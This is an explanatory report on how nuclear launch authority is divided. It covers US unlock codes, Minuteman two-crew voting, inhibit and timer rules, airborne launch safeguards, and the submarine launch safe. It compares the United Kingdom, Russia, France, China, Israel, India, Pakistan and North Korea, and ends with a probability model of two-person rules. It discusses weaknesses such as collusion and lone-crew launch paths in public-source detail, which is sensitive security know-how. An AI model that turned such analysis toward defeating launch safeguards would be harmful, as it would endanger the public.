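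According to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), technicians unlock the PALs on warheads for long-range missiles, both silo-based and submarine-launched, before fitting the warheads. Elliott was less certain about how PALs on silo-based missiles work, but the later account carries some weight because Philippe had been a safety and security engineer for strategic nuclear weapons. The lock therefore protects these warheads in storage and transit. Once the missile is on alert, a separate coded system controls the launch, and its codes arrive with the president's order.

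The B-1 bomber had a similar arrangement when it carried nuclear weapons. Ground crews unlocked the PALs before take-off because the aircraft had no cockpit control for them. The aircrew then needed another code to release the bombs, and personnel on the ground could withhold that code until an order came.

Blair and colleagues examine what happens to the launch codes after a president orders a small nuclear strike. In the simplest case, crews receive a selective unlock code that lets them fire particular missiles at particular targets. They may have keys for other missiles but cannot use them.

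A president might release more than that in case a missile failed, a target moved, or an attack cut communications while the president was being flown out of Washington. The order might include codes for backup strikes, with instructions on when to carry them out. At the extreme, the president could release a universal unlock code, which would go to every missile crew and command post at once and allow them to launch everything.

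The codes would then no longer prevent an unauthorised second strike. Strategic Command or the Pentagon's command centre could send further launch orders without the president, and any two crews in a squadron could supply the votes needed to launch without any further order. Blair and colleagues do not predict that officers would abuse this freedom. They worry at least as much about garbled messages and lost contact, and conclude that the United States should rely less on limited nuclear strikes. Their argument depends on how much a president would release in advance, and there is no wartime experience to judge that by.

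Withdrawing the permission takes much longer than giving it. If the fighting paused, the National Security Agency would have to issue new codes, and couriers would have to carry them and the associated equipment to each missile base and submarine. Changing the codes at a missile base often takes a full day. Some submarines would need days or weeks just to return to port, and until then their missiles could still be launched without authorisation.

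## How do missile crews share the power to launch?

Once a launch order and its codes have arrived, a missile crew has everything it needs from headquarters to launch. Protection then depends on how the equipment and rules divide the launch among several people. To launch a Minuteman, the American land-based missile, two officers must act together in one underground launch centre, and a second crew in another centre must normally agree.

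Most public step-by-step accounts of a launch describe the Cold War versions of this equipment, Minuteman I and II, while the Air Force's published safety rules cover Minuteman III, the version now in service. The main steps of a launch have stayed much the same, although some of the controls have changed.

### From the message to the key turn

Each launch centre has primary responsibility for ten missiles in distant silos, and cables connect it to the other 40 missiles in its squadron. Mitch Cannon, a retired chief master sergeant, describes a centre from about 1968 in *Appendix 10.1 Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016). A guard above ground checked each visitor and then exchanged a security code with the crew below. Only the crew could unlock the door to the elevator room, and only they opened the capsule's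 blast door, from inside, so an intruder had to deceive both the guard and the crew.

According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Historic Resource Study*, when one crew relieved another, each arriving officer put a personal padlock on the red metal box that held the launch keys, so neither could open it without the other. A similar practice seems to continue, since Air Force Global Strike Command's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Operations* (2018) requires each officer to bring a four-digit combination lock to alert duty.

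A launch would begin with an alarm and a coded message over the loudspeaker. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023, amended December 2024) require both officers to authenticate the order before they send any command to enable or launch a missile. They cannot accept a familiar voice in place of the codes. In 1977 crews were told to stand by for a message from the president, and waited anxiously for an authentication code. Jimmy Carter then came on to say hello, because he was visiting their headquarters and wanted to see how the system worked.

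If the codes matched, the officers would remove their locks, take out the keys and strap themselves into their chairs in case a nearby explosion shook the capsule. The deputy commander would then enable the missiles. On Minuteman I, this only required flipping switches in a row of ten. A continuous tone from the centre to each silo kept the missile safe, and flipping a switch cut off the tone. A crew could do this without any information from outside. The Air Force later added a panel on which the deputy had to dial an unlock code with thumbwheels, so a crew without the code could no longer enable its missiles, provided the code was really secret.

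The Park Service's history also describes a conference call at this point, in which the squadron's command post checked that the crews were ready and told them to launch on their own count. The commander counted down and both officers turned their keys at the same moment. The launch switch was spring-loaded and came to rest in a "code used" position, so anyone could later see that somebody had turned it. On Minuteman III, crews must leave the enable and launch switches in their "set" position until they have authenticated an order.

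In the older centres, the switches were too far apart for one officer to turn both keys. The distance was 12 feet, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The museum puts the whole sequence at less than five minutes, including opening the silo doors.

The newer consoles seat the two officers closer together, so they rely on the number of controls rather than the distance between the officers. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an account from a missile wing's public affairs office, that a crew must turn a key and three "cooperative" switches simultaneously. These four controls would occupy both hands of both officers. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III* notes that the new console works faster than its predecessors but still needs two people.

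Titan II, a larger missile that the United States retired in the 1980s, also relied on distance. Wellerstein quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who writes that its two switches had to be turned at the same time and were too far apart for one person to turn both. Each Titan II complex had a single missile and its own crew. No second crew elsewhere had a vote, so two officers with the necessary codes could complete a launch, whereas two Minuteman officers normally supply only half of what a launch requires.

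### A vote from another centre

Distance and extra switches stop an officer acting alone, but not two officers who agree to misuse their missiles. The second layer of control guards against such collusion. According to Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, a crew's key turn sends a vote to the chosen missiles anywhere in the squadron, and two votes from different crews launch them. An unauthorised launch would normally require at least four officers in two capsules, as well as the unlock code.

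The other crews can also intervene by sending an inhibit command, which tells a missile to disregard a launch command. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command to enable or launch must begin sending inhibits immediately. Cannon describes an inhibit switch that shared a panel with the launch switch. A plastic cover could protect the panel from accidental knocks, but crews normally left it open because the safety rules required instant access to the inhibit switch.

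A crew can stop a missile's launch only if it can see that missile's status. On the early equipment, each centre could view the status of only its own ten missiles. Modifications in the late 1960s and early 1970s let every centre monitor all 50 missiles in the squadron, though it could display only ten at once. The U.S. Air Force now requires at least two centres to monitor each operational silo and to be able to inhibit a launch from it.

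Wiese quotes an officer who says that one crew cannot launch by itself. The safety rules suggest that a single crew's launch command could take effect after a delay if no other centre inhibits it. They require a "one-vote timer" to run for at least 30 minutes, which gives other centres time to notice the command and inhibit it. This delay would be unnecessary if a lone vote could never take effect.

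This delayed mode lets a lone surviving crew carry out a valid order, which a strict two-vote rule would prevent if an attack destroyed four of a squadron's five centres. The launch goes ahead if half an hour passes without an inhibit, on the assumption that nobody else is left to object. Other crews can stop a rogue crew if they are alive and watching. This safeguard fails if they are alive but cannot see the silo or reach it with a command, which is why the requirement for two monitoring centres matters so much.

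However, Wiese reports that several centres can override one centre's inhibit of an authorised launch. Otherwise, a single crew that panicked, defected or refused on principle could keep the whole squadron's missiles in their silos. An officer who refuses to turn a key therefore withholds only one crew's vote, and other crews can proceed. In principle, the override could also help several disloyal crews overrule a loyal one. The main defence against that is to keep the unlock code out of the centres until the president has given an order.

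### When launch centres drop out

The rules must also cover peacetime failures, because a broken cable or an equipment fault can leave only one centre in contact with a silo. The number of people and places needed for a launch therefore depends on the situation.

| Situation | What a launch requires | Main check on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| At least two centres working | Votes from two crews in separate centres | Inhibits from other centres |
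| Only one centre votes | At least 30 minutes without an effective inhibit | Other centres have time to intervene |
| One working centre, peacetime | The crew cannot launch, because it has only the inhibit code | No launch codes in the centre |
| One working centre, high alert | Launch panels released by higher authority | Two full crews in the same centre |
| No working centre | Commands from an aircraft | Split key material and authentication by the airborne crew |

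If only one crew is left in control of a silo in peacetime, it must erase its launch codes. Its console keeps the inhibit code, so the crew can prevent a launch but not cause one. Both officers must stay awake. Alternatively, a maintenance team can make the missile safe by hand, using a switch or pins in the silo. The Air Force accepts temporarily losing the use of some missiles rather than leaving two people in sole control of them.

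The rules change as war approaches. At advanced levels of readiness, a crew in a lone centre may keep its launch codes, and the Air Force can begin "emergency combat capability" operations. It sends coded launch panels and a second crew to the centre, putting four officers on duty. At least two must be awake, and both crews must authenticate an order before anyone sends an enable or launch command.

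This keeps the same number of people but no longer separates them. Four officers in one capsule can talk one another into a mistake, and one intruder or false message can affect them all. Still, the missiles stay usable after the squadron has lost its other centres, and four officers are more of a check than a single crew.

### The crew in the air

An airborne crew can also launch the missiles. During the Cold War, the Air Force kept a general airborne in a command post called Looking Glass, in case an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. Specially equipped E-6B aircraft now serve as the back-up if the launch centres lose command of their silos, according to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *LGM-30 Minuteman III*. In the Park Service's accounts, an aircraft could also supply the second vote when only one centre on the ground had voted.

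The missiles do not normally accept commands from an aircraft. Ground crews must deny the aircraft access until their emergency procedures authorise it, and must keep a "hold-off timer" from reaching zero before then. The wording suggests that live crews keep resetting the timer. If an attack killed them all, the timer would run out and the silos would start monitoring for the aircraft's signals. As with the one-vote timer, silence is taken as evidence that the people with the first claim to control are gone. When no ground centre can keep an unauthorised aircraft out, the Air Force requires crews to safe the affected missiles by hand.

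A plane that could command missiles across several states would be dangerous if stolen or misused, so the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Airborne Launch Control System* (2022) divide the secret material needed to operate the system. The cryptographic key comes in two halves, on separate devices. Once the crew has loaded both halves, two locks secure the equipment, and no one person may know both combinations or control both keys. The officers who would launch from the aircraft may not at the same time be custodians of the unlock documents. Anyone who knows any part of the current worldwide unlock values needs an escort to board.

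The airborne crew keeps the launch system switched off until the crew has authenticated an order. An alert aircraft may not wait on the ground at a base with an active missile wing, perhaps because a single attack could then destroy both the main system and its back-up. It also may not park where crews are arming bombers with nuclear weapons.

One exception favours the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. Before take-off, the crew must check that it can erase the stored key in case the aircraft crashes or falls into the wrong hands. A failed check normally counts against flying, but the aircraft takes off anyway if a war order directs it to, because an aircraft destroyed on the runway is no use as a back-up.

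### Who may be alone, and who may be there at all

The launch centre is a "no-lone zone", a place that nobody may occupy alone. This matters for maintenance as much as for launch, because a technician who tampered with a console could defeat the two-key system months before anyone turned the keys. At each crew change, or after 24 hours without one, a two-person team checks numbered seals on the launch panel and other critical equipment. If all the seals on a component are broken or in doubt, two people must guard it continuously until the crew has restored or replaced the seals.

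Under the two-person rule, each member of a team must be able to recognise a wrong act by the other, but they need not watch each other constantly. A 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction allowed one member to go briefly out of sight where constant observation was unsafe or physically impossible. It also allowed departures from the rule in a genuine emergency, which did not include a war-plan exercise. The Air Force has since merged that instruction into its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020).

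The 2013 instruction also let foreign nationals serve on a two-person team at allied bases, under the separate rules for NATO strike aircraft. As with the German guards of 1962, such a team does not protect against misuse by the ally's own forces.

Inside the launch centre, one officer may sleep while the other keeps watch, but both must be awake at riskier moments, such as when the container of authentication codes is unlocked. A mid-1970s change to shorter tours of duty allowed one officer to sleep. According to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting*, the change cut the number of Minuteman crew members by a third and required new equipment to prevent the officer who was awake from launching alone.

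The separation also applies to the people who prepare the codes. No individual, courier team or installation team may have access to codes that together reveal everything needed to enable or launch a weapon. Anyone who has seen the current code values needs an escort to enter a launch centre or silo that contains operational codes. Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota changes its codes every year, according to an officer's remarks in a base press release quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Crews have to open each silo to change the codes, which can take up to 20 hours.

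The U.S. Air Force conducts "unauthorized launch studies" to find gaps in these arrangements. Analysts look for ways that one or more people, with or without legitimate access, could bypass a weapon system's safety and security features. The findings help shape the safety rules, but they would also help a conspirator, so the Air Force restricts even senior commanders who have read them. A wing commander may visit a launch centre while one of its officers sleeps, but only if he has seen neither the studies nor the current unlock codes.

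### Choosing people who will turn the key

The Personnel Reliability Program governs who may have access to nuclear weapons. It screens people for mental and physical fitness and personal conduct, and continues to monitor them afterwards. According to Wiese, it is meant to remove both people who are more likely to launch without an order from the president and people who are less likely to turn their keys when they receive one.

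The second aim limits what the two-person rule can achieve. The two officers guard against each other's mistakes and misconduct, but the Air Force has selected both for their readiness to carry out a valid order. Because it does not want the second officer to reconsider the president's decision, the officers' agreement is good evidence that the order is authentic but weak evidence that it is wise.

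It was also hard to find men with the right temperament for the job. In 1963 a personnel officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, told the Saturday Evening Post that the command needed a kind of hermit, but that a hermit would lack the other qualities it wanted. The magazine observed that more intelligent men would get bored with the routine in the capsule sooner. Early crews were experienced aviators, but by the 1970s most missile officers were between 22 and 30 and few had flown.

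Training makes the procedure familiar enough to perform under stress. New officers completed 25 to 30 sessions in a launch-centre simulator at Vandenberg Air Force Base, according to University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016). The sessions ranged from reporting a fault to launching a squadron. Wiese reports that crews at operational bases return to the simulator every month to practise handling war orders, weapon faults and codes.

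### Testing a launch without launching

The Air Force tests the equipment in three main ways. Twice a year it runs a Simulated Electronic Launch-Minuteman test, in which crews at an operational base go through the whole procedure, including the key turn, but the missile stays in its silo. The Nautilus Institute reports that the Air Force also fires an unarmed missile each year on a command from the airborne system. A third exercise, Giant Ball, checks radio contact between aircraft and silos. Strategic Command treats a connection rate of 99 per cent as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable.

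A simulated launch at a working base is risky because real missiles stand on alert nearby. Before the test, technicians disconnect the test silos from the cables that carry commands to the rest of the squadron. They load test codes in place of the operational launch codes and pin the missiles' ignition and arming devices in the safe position. Two people who took no part in that work then inspect it. When the aircraft sends its first enable command, controllers check every silo in the command to make sure none outside the test has responded. If one has, they stop until they have found and corrected the cause.

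These tests give good evidence about switches, cables and practised procedures, but less about how launches would go in a war. Peter Hayes, who wrote the Nautilus Institute's analysis, gives an example with invented figures. If a missile works 90 per cent of the time and a crew has an 85 per cent chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it, the combined chance is 76.5 per cent. The actual figures for crews are secret, and Hayes doubts that any single figure could describe them. He draws on the physicist Ashton Carter, who argued in 1987 that contact with the force would change from minute to minute during an attack as aircraft moved, batteries ran down and relay stations disappeared.

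Drills also cannot settle how crews would behave in a real emergency. Crews in a simulated launch know that no missile will leave its silo, so their performance is poor evidence of whether they would turn the keys if they believed millions would die. It is equally hard to test whether a crew would notice a rogue vote from another centre and inhibit it within half an hour, since no crew has ever had to stop a real one.

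### What Sentinel may change

The Air Force plans to replace Minuteman III with a new missile called Sentinel. It has also been working on a successor to the airborne launch system, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *LGM-30 Minuteman III* describes as obsolete. It does not appear to have published how Sentinel crews will share control, so it is unclear whether the new system will keep the requirement for two votes, the delayed single vote or the power of several centres to override one.

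Replacing Minuteman with Sentinel will also remove a protection that nobody designed. Minuteman's launch network has almost no connection to outside computers, and its equipment is so old that most modern machines cannot communicate with it. Code controllers call this "protection through antiquity", according to Wiese. Sentinel's designers will have to build in some of that isolation deliberately and test it in software.

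## How do submarines and other nuclear states divide launch authority?

Until 1997, the crew of an American missile submarine could launch without the outside code that a Minuteman crew needs. The crew had the missiles, keys and firing equipment on board, and the main obstacle to an unauthorised launch was the number of people who had to take part.

### American submarines before the lock

Mel Lyman, a retired submarine captain, describes the older procedure in an article for the Naval Submarine League. A launch message had to match the crew's sealed authentication code, be in exactly the right format, and make sense in the circumstances. If it passed these checks, the captain announced over the loudspeakers that he had an order to release nuclear weapons. The executive officer, his second in command, made a similar announcement on a separate telephone circuit, and the weapons crew could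 act only if it heard both. The Navy never used those words in drills, so the crew would have known the order was real.

The Navy argued for years that this made a coded lock redundant. In its view, PALs were meant to stop two officers in a capsule, or a pilot and co-pilot, from starting a war on their own, whereas a submarine launch needed many more people. The other reasons for PALs were also weaker at sea, where no foreign troops had custody of the missiles and an enemy was unlikely to capture them. Radio contact with submarines was difficult, which strengthened General Lemnitzer's old objection that a missing code could block a genuine launch.

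A weakness of the argument from numbers is that most participants cannot judge the order for themselves. A technician in the missile compartment heard two announcements but did not see the message. A captain and an executive officer acting together, perhaps with the help of the officers who authenticated messages, could have deceived much of the crew. An unauthorised launch therefore required fewer disloyal people than it took to work the equipment.

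Captains may also be more willing than missile crews on land to question an order that looks wrong. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a comparison of all nine nuclear-armed states, mentions reports that the Navy expects a captain to make contact if a launch order seems out of place. At least one captain said that in peacetime he would insist on confirmation and a justification. This is thin evidence of how captains in general would behave, and a submarine that transmits risks revealing its position.

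### The fail-safe review of 1990 to 1992

In February 1990 Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that he would propose a broad review of the safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch. He called it a "fail-safe review", after a 1962 novel, and wanted President George H. W. Bush to challenge the Soviet Union to do the same.

Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired the committee that carried out the American review. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee was asked to consider whether to put coded control devices on sea-based nuclear weapons. It was also asked to consider devices that could destroy any American nuclear weapon after launch. The government has released the report only in redacted form, and large parts of the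 review are still classified.

Lyman says that the committee considered the argument that a submarine crew might go rogue and judged it fallacious. It still recommended a lock, because the end of the Cold War meant the Navy could accept slightly less readiness in return for a lower risk of nuclear war, and because a second code from outside would give the captain more confidence that an order was genuine. Lyman's account is detailed, but he is a Navy insider defending the service's old position, and outsiders cannot check it against the full report.

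Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told the Navy to comply, and President Clinton later made the requirement a presidential directive. The Navy installed the new system in every missile submarine in the summer of 1997 and brought it fully into operation on 1 October.

The system locks up the captain's key, which is needed to operate the launch equipment. The crew used to keep this key in a safe that two of its members could open, but it is now in a safe whose combination nobody on board knows. When a launch order arrives, the crew works out the combination from a value in the message and opens the safe. Lyman prefers not to call this a PAL, because it locks one component of the firing system, not the individual missiles and warheads.

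The designers had to satisfy both halves of the always/never dilemma. A team on shore sets the safe's combination in two groups, each of which knows only half of it. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and either one opens it, so one jammed lock does not stop a launch. In k-of-n terms, learning the full combination on shore requires both groups (2-of-2), while opening the safe requires only one working lock (1-of-2).

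The Navy also insisted that the device not lengthen the launch message, delay a launch or make the missiles less reliable. The crew therefore derives the combination while other preparations continue. The system had to allow test launches from a submarine carrying armed missiles, and it could not alter equipment that the United States shared with Britain, which had bought the same missile.

Different organisations create and distribute the authentication values and the unlock values, and the two sets come together only at the highest levels of command, so a forger would have to compromise both. It is not publicly known how long the safe would resist a crew with tools and weeks at sea.

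The review has become a model for arms-control advocates. Isabelle Williams argues in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that every nuclear-armed state should conduct a similar review, partly because AI may influence how leaders read warnings and weigh their options.

### Britain's letters and its missing lock

British submarine crews still have everything on board that they need to launch their nuclear missiles, an arrangement that the United States gave up. Britain's only nuclear weapons are Trident missiles on four submarines, one of which is always on patrol.

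Only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. The historian Peter Hennessy wrote that the chief of the defence staff, the head of the armed forces, must add his own codes to the prime minister's. Lewis and Tertrais reject this, citing former officials who vigorously dispute it. Rear Admiral John Gower, who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, also contradicts it in *United Kingdom* (2019), where he writes that the military has no formal role in the decision and advises only on whether an option is feasible.

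Two people check the order at every later stage. A civilian and a military official authenticate it with the prime minister, two officers do so at the Navy's headquarters at Northwood, and two more do so on the submarine. Gower adds that neither officer on board is the captain, and that they decode the message with two separate sets of cryptographic material matching the sets in London. The captain and the executive officer then open a safe containing the codes and the firing trigger.

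None of these checks physically prevents a disloyal crew from firing without an order.

British governments were slow to admit this. In 1978 a member of Parliament asked whether British submarines had a mechanism linked to the government that would stop a commander from firing on his own initiative. The defence secretary replied that the weapons were under "the closest political control", according to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament. In 1995 Lord Kennet asked whether the new Trident missiles would have coded locks and, if so, whether Britain alone would control them. The government declined to discuss the details (Hansard, 1995).

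The BBC reported in November 2007 that a British submarine commander could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) says the Ministry of Defence did not dispute the lack of a PAL. The ministry called such safeguards "not relevant" because a launch required a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150, who would have to be satisfied that the prime minister had given the order. The US Navy had made the same argument earlier, and the British version has the same weakness.

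Gower gives another reason, which is harder to answer. Soon after taking office, each prime minister writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government and its means of sending orders. In the past, officials have given prime ministers options that include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the captain and placing the submarine under allied command. If the letter ordered retaliation, a captain who needed an unlock code from London could not obey, because nobody would be left to send one.

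For the letters to work, the crew must therefore be able to launch by itself. Before opening the letter, the captain must complete a long, exhaustive procedure and judge whether the government has really gone, which no code can do for him. If he is wrong, he may carry out a real instruction from the prime minister in circumstances for which it was never meant.

A lock could also have raised doubts about Britain's independence, because the United States supplies the missiles. Allison's *Britain has full operational control over Trident* gives the absence of PALs as one reason to regard the force as sovereign.

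The missiles on Britain's submarines have had no targets assigned since 1994, and the submarine on patrol is normally at several days' notice to fire. This provides some protection because it gives the government time for second thoughts in most crises. However, it does not lock the missiles, because the submarine also carries the information it needs to assign targets.

#### A captain's private condition

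Robert Forsyth, who served on Britain's earlier Polaris submarines as both second in command and captain, described another way crews could depart from policy. In a comment published with Gower's paper, he wrote that he and his counterpart had agreed not to fire unless they had positive indications that Britain was under attack. He also argued that a captain cannot escape legal responsibility by following orders, and that a captain on patrol lacks the information to judge whether a first strike would be lawful.

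Gower wrote in reply that, if Forsyth's account was true, the two men had betrayed the prime minister's trust and left a "gaping hole" in the security of Britain and NATO. He added that an officer with such objections should have resigned.

Both men describe how the captain and the executive officer of a British submarine can each withhold something that a launch needs. The government cannot know beforehand whether they will. The Ministry of Defence relies on officers to refuse false orders and obey genuine ones. Forsyth and his colleague had privately added a condition, which would have made an unwise first strike less likely and retaliation less certain.

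#### The key to the WE.177 bomb

Britain relied on similar trust for the WE.177, a bomb that entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1966 and later with the Royal Navy. In 1964 its managers decided to fit a lock that blocked access to the switches used to set the weapon, according to BASIC's *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme* (2019). The lock was meant to prevent anyone from setting the bomb off improperly or turning it into a dud.

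The Navy armed its bombs with "strike enabling keys". Each ship kept the keys in a safe inside another safe, along with the tables for authenticating orders, and applied the two-person rule. An anonymous contributor to *WE177*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, says there was one set, made up of a key to enable the weapon and an Allen key to set how it would burst and drop. The contributor also says that nobody could be alone with the weapon, and that it needed no dual key because Britain owned it outright. An online recollection is weak evidence, but this one matches BASIC's account on the enabling key.

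An ordinary key works without a message from headquarters, so London could not stop anyone who held it from turning it. Political control therefore depended on the safes and the people who guarded them.

Britain did add political conditions when it sent these bombs to West Germany in the early 1970s. NATO's commander needed specific British permission to use them, and Britain promised to consult the West German government if there was time. Engineers installed a hotline between London and Bonn for these consultations. West Germany would have a chance to object, but it held no key that could prevent the bombs' use.

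### Must two of three Russian officials agree?

Bruce Blair, whom Lewis and Tertrais cite, wrote that the Soviet president and defence minister had the right to order the use of nuclear weapons, while the chief of the General Staff and the commanders of the forces had the ability to carry it out. The General Staff, the military's central headquarters, held the launch codes. At least until the early 1990s, it and the commanders had to send different codes to the units, which gave the units a further check on the order.

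A separate branch of the defence ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, has custody of the warheads and reports directly to the minister. For land and air forces, it is unclear whether moving warheads to the launch units requires its own order or is covered by the launch authorisation. If it requires its own order, a rogue missile commander would also need the custodians' cooperation, but only for weapons whose warheads were still in storage.

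The best-known part of the system is a briefcase called Cheget, which entered service in 1985. The president and the defence minister reportedly each have one, and the chief of the General Staff probably does too. The briefcases are communication devices designed to let leaders respond quickly to a surprise attack, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch. After the leaders give permission, the General Staff sends the launch order. Two officers must then act together at the launch site.

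A common claim is that two of the three officials must agree. Lewis and Tertrais report no such rule, and the sources they use point in other directions:

- Russia's military doctrine of 2014 gives the decision to the president alone.
- Valery Yarynich, the author of a standard book on the system, wrote in 2003 that the three officials prepare the authorisation together.
- Blair wrote that, until 1991, the president and the defence minister each had to send a code, and the chief of the General Staff combined them and added his own.

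Blair describes a 3-of-3 rule, under which the president, the minister and the chief of the General Staff could each block a launch. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the minister and the chief could launch against the president's wishes. That rule would also keep a launch possible if one of the three died. Lewis and Tertrais suggest that the minister might take over in an emergency, but a line of succession applies only when the president cannot act, and does not let two subordinates outvote him.

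Nobody outside the Russian system seems to know whether the president can launch nuclear weapons alone. Lewis and Tertrais think that the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff may each be able to block a launch by refusing to validate the order, but only if the older procedures still apply. They also ask whether Dmitry Medvedev, president from 2008 to 2012, could have used nuclear weapons without the approval of his prime minister, Vladimir Putin. Russia also has a last-resort system, Perimeter, which can pass on a launch order after an attack has cut off the leadership.

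### France, China and Israel

Lewis and Tertrais point out that "two-man rule" can mean that two people must act together, that a separate official must verify each step, or that the launchers and the warheads have separate chains of command. Their account of the remaining states dates from 2019, and some of its sources are much older.

In France the president decides and need not consult anyone. People who know the system say the head of the president's personal military staff then authenticates the order by entering his own code. The chief of the defence staff makes sure the forces carry out the order the president gave.

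France puts more emphasis on verification than most nuclear states. A "security chain", separate from the chain that carries out the order, checks only that an order to use the weapons is the president's and that the forces follow it exactly. It usually includes a special unit of the Gendarmerie, a military police force, which reports to the defence minister's office. An inspector who reports directly to the president checks that the whole arrangement works. The people who verify an order therefore have different superiors from those who execute it, which makes collusion harder.

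China's official documents place its nuclear forces under the Central Military Commission, the body that directs the armed forces. Xi Jinping chairs it and was the only civilian among the seven members chosen in 2017, so Lewis and Tertrais think the decision would probably be his alone. He might consult the party's highest political body if there were time.

An order could go straight from the central staff to a launch unit, bypassing the headquarters in between. This saves time but removes several chances for an officer to notice a mistake. According to research that Lewis and Tertrais quote, the system aborts a launch if any step fails verification, and several steps need two authorised officers.

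China traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and one analyst says that the two had separate commands and would receive separate orders. A submarine on patrol cannot keep them apart, because it must carry its missiles ready to fire. In 2019 experts disagreed on whether the navy would control the whole weapon, the rocket force would take over the submarines, or the navy would run the submarines while the rocket force kept control of the missiles and warheads.

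Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Lewis and Tertrais believe its arrangements, first made in 1967, require the prime minister and at least one other authority, probably the defence minister. They cannot tell whether this second person must consent or only authenticates the order. The journalist Seymour Hersh alleged in 1991 that a launch required three keys from top civilian and military leaders. Israeli prime ministers have sometimes also served as defence minister, and it is unclear who would then be the second authority.

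### Committees in India and Pakistan, one leader in North Korea

India gives the decision to a Political Council of senior ministers, which the prime minister chairs. Its 2017 military doctrine describes the council as the only body empowered to decide on nuclear issues, but also says that the ultimate decision to use the weapons "rests solely with the prime minister". The council may therefore be able to discuss a launch but not block it.

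The national security adviser may matter more in practice. He connects the political leaders with the command that runs the nuclear forces, and the political scientist Vipin Narang suggests that the prime minister may be unable to release the weapons without him.

India used to keep its warheads with civilian agencies until an order came. If the 2017 doctrine is accurate, the military command now controls both the warheads and the missiles, which removes a strong barrier against military misuse. The change may let India launch faster, and separate storage would be hard to maintain with a submarine force anyway.

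Pakistan comes closest to having its top leaders vote on nuclear use. A committee of five civilian leaders and four military chiefs, chaired by the prime minister, makes the decision. Pakistan affirmed a principle of unanimity in 2003, but in 2008 a retired general who had run the programme said that a majority would be enough if the members could not agree.

Lewis and Tertrais's own figures do not show a military majority on the committee, although the pair cite one as evidence that the armed forces are the real decision-makers. The military side equals the civilians' five members only if it includes the officer who runs the nuclear programme, and since 2010 he has been the committee's secretary, not a full member. The generals may still dominate, but that would come from the army's political power in Pakistan.

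Pakistan also divides the enabling code among three people, according to a former official. Two people may be enough to move a warhead, but three are needed to use it. A 2010 law weakens the case that control is shared, because it allows the prime minister to delegate powers to senior officers, who may pass them on to any employee. The prime minister must consult the committee first and may set limits.

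North Korea shared launch authority the least of the nine states compared. A 2013 law allowed nuclear use only on the "final order" of the supreme commander, Kim Jong Un. Senior officers might advise him, but North Korea was the only state that did not claim to require two people at any point. Lewis and Tertrais thought the country might have arranged for an automatic response if an attack destroyed the capital, though they had no firm evidence.

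The table describes the American submarine force as it has worked since 1997. The entries for countries other than the United States and Britain come mainly from Lewis and Tertrais and may be out of date.

| Force or state | Who decides | Who else must concur | Lock or physical control | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US submarines | President | Nobody in the decision; several officers on board in the launch | Captain's key in a safe that opens with a code from outside | Good on the main steps; details classified |
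| Britain | Prime minister | Nobody in the decision; pairs of people authenticate the order | No coded lock; safes and crew procedures | Good; former officials and the ministry agree |
| Russia | President | Possibly the defence minister and chief of the General Staff | General Staff holds the launch codes; separate warhead custodians | Fair on the older system, weak on current rules |
| France | President | Head of the president's military staff reportedly enters a code | Coded controls; separate security chain | Fair; legal texts and testimony |
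| China | Central Military Commission, probably Xi Jinping alone | Unknown | Launch codes and verification steps; separate warhead storage in the past | Weak, especially for submarines |
| Israel | Prime minister | Probably the defence minister | Unknown; Hersh alleged three keys | Weak |
| India | Prime minister, within the Political Council | Possibly the national security adviser | No coded lock reported; civilian warhead custody in the past | Good on who decides, weak on the rest |
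| Pakistan | Committee chaired by the prime minister | Consensus, or a majority if that fails | Enabling code divided among three people | Fair; mostly law and officials' statements |
| North Korea | Supreme leader | Nobody known | Unknown | Weak beyond the 2013 law |

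## When does a second key add protection?

Most nuclear states appear to require at least two people to act at some point before a launch. Adding a second key-holder makes a wrongful launch less likely, but it also makes it less certain that a genuine launch order will be carried out. Both effects are easy to calculate if each key-holder fails independently of the others. But banks, airlines and hospitals also make people work in pairs, and their experience suggests that both people often fail together.

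### Two error rates

Let *p* be the chance that one key-holder consents wrongly on a given occasion, through malice, error or deception, and let *q* be the chance that one key-holder is unavailable when a genuine order comes.

Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a wrongful launch needs at least *k* wrongful consents. If the key-holders are independent and each consents wrongly with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *i* of them do so is C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. Summing these terms from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n* gives the rate of wrongful launches.

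A genuine launch fails when more than *n* − *k* key-holders are unavailable, because fewer than *k* are left. The same sum gives the rate of these failures, with *q* in place of *p* and *i* running from *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*.

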